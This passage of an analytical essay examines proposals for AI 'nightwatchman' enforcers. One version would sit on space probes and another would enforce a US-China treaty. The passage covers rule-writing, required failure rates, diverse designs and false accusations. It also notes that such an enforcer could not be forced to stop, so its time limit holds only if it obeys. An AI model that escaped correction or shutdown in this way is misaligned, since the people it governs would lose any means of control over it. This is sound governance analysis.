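The essay suggests dividing the work, so that one system decides on an action, a second checks that it is within the watchman's remit and a third carries it out. This would make wrongful interventions less likely, but it would also make the watchman more likely to do nothing when it should act. Suppose two independently designed systems each have a 1% chance of wrongly approving an intervention and a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If both must approve, the chance of a wrongful intervention falls to 0.01%, but the chance of wrongly doing nothing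 rises to about 2%. If approval from either one were enough, the two figures would be reversed.

If the United States and China could not trust any shared system, each could build its own watchman. The Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one the rest of the world. But if China moved against Taiwan, the two watchmen might disagree about whether to intervene, and the treaty would need a way to settle the dispute.

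### Writing a short list of prohibitions

The fifth premise also includes the claim that someone could write the code of rules. Forethought's code has three: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. Only the rule against destroying the universe is reasonably clear.

A rule against suffering requires a test for suffering in minds that may be nothing like human ones. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one reader called the plan's rules against slavery and torture ill-defined and far from sufficient. The reply was that agreeing to tolerate each other's beliefs had worked better than religious wars, so a few basic rules might be preferable to a struggle over everyone's values. But a short list of rules can permit things people would later regret. For example, believers could instruct their AI systems to keep them faithful to one doctrine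 forever without breaking either rule. One participant suggested a further rule against permanent commitments made without awareness of what they rule out, though additions like this make the enforcer's powers less minimal.

A watchman that protects property rights also protects whatever distribution of property exists when it starts work. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to letting wealth held before advanced AI determine who owns the galaxies. Someone with 1,000 galaxies could power roughly 1,000 times as many years of life as someone with one. The essay suggests banning people from selling their shares, or allocating space in stages, starting with the first 1,000 light-years. A reader pointed out that people could copy themselves to claim more in later rounds. The author replied that the rules could count all copies as one person, which the watchman would then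 have to check.

The treaty version has to define aggression. Readers of the treaty essay asked whether Chinese police officers sent to make arrests in Taiwan would count as an invasion, and whether anyone could help a persecuted region secede. The essay proposes settling foreseeable disputes in the treaty, even if this means a regrettable exception for Taiwan, and leaving the rest to a panel of people or AI systems. It cites the US Constitution as a precedent, because the states all wanted a union and compromised on slavery and representation to get it. A panel would make the rules workable, but whoever chose its members would influence what the watchman did.

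### Enforcement that almost never fails

Forethought wants the expected number of watchman failures, across all settlements and all future time, to be well below one. Its paper mentions billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each. Even one billion galaxies with one million settled systems each would make 10¹⁵ settlements. To keep expected failures to 0.01, each watchman could have at most a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of failing during its whole existence.

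Testing could not establish such a low failure rate, because engineers would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ complete trials without a failure, 300 times the number of settlements, to support it with 95% confidence. Forethought relies instead on backups, error correction and formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification). A proof could rule out many programming mistakes, but it would not establish that the specification covered every dangerous act or that the hardware would behave as assumed in the proof.

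Stone sets even more demanding conditions. An adequate system would have to know every route to a galactic disaster, observe all activity along those routes and have the power to stop anyone. Stone says these conditions "basically describe God" and acknowledges that such a system seems authoritarian.

False accusations would also be a problem. If one industrial project in a trillion were a real attempt to build a forbidden weapon, and the watchman wrongly flagged one harmless project in a billion, it would make about 1,000 false accusations for every correct one. An inspection would do innocent builders little harm, but destroying their factory would do them serious harm, and the nearest authority that could hear an appeal might be years away at the speed of light.

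### One flaw in every copy

Each watchman would be too powerful for its settlement to resist, and if they all had the same design, one bug could affect them all. Forethought acknowledges this and suggests using different designs to enforce the same code. However, using more designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw:

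| | One design everywhere | Ten designs, each in a tenth of settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one design is flawed | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all settlements have a flawed watchman | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Expected share of settlements affected | 1% | 1% |

Using ten designs is much safer if a flaw turns watchmen into tyrants, because the other settlements remain free. It is more dangerous if a flaw lets someone trigger vacuum decay, because one failure could destroy every settlement within reach. The best number of designs therefore depends on which disaster is more likely.

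A reader of the treaty essay suggested a related arrangement for Earth, in which each jurisdiction would have its own watchman and people could move to the jurisdiction they preferred. This would limit the damage one bad watchman could do. But if one jurisdiction tolerated research on dangerous pathogens, an outbreak could still reach all the others.

### Permanent rules and lost options

Forethought also admits its proposal could lock in bad rules. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could stop moral and social progress, but dangerous actors could find loopholes in one that is too narrow, or rewrite one that is too easily changed. Votes could update the code, but as the universe expands, distant settlements would eventually stop receiving messages. Forethought replies that people should settle the code only after long reflection, and that the alternatives might close off more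 options. For example, a single ASI making all important decisions would leave settlers far less freedom.

Constant surveillance would make life worse for some people, however well the watchman behaved. Forethought answers that surveillance could vary with the stakes. The watchman might let a few people avoid their taxes but watch very closely for attempts to trigger vacuum decay. Similar limits did not reassure critics of the treaty version, one of whom warned that a worldwide monopoly on force comes alarmingly close to worldwide authoritarianism.

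A time limit could reduce the danger. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about space. The watchmen on probes could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, but nothing would then prevent astronomical suffering within a galaxy. A time limit also works only if the watchman obeys it, since nobody in the settlement could force it to stop.

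A comment on *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests gaining experience before anyone leaves the solar system. Each person would first get ten times their current resources, rather than a share of the universe at once, and everyone would see what went wrong before the next tenfold increase. About seven more steps would bring people to their share of the Sun's total output. If flaws in the rules or the enforcer appeared during this period, messages would still take hours to arrive, not millions of years.
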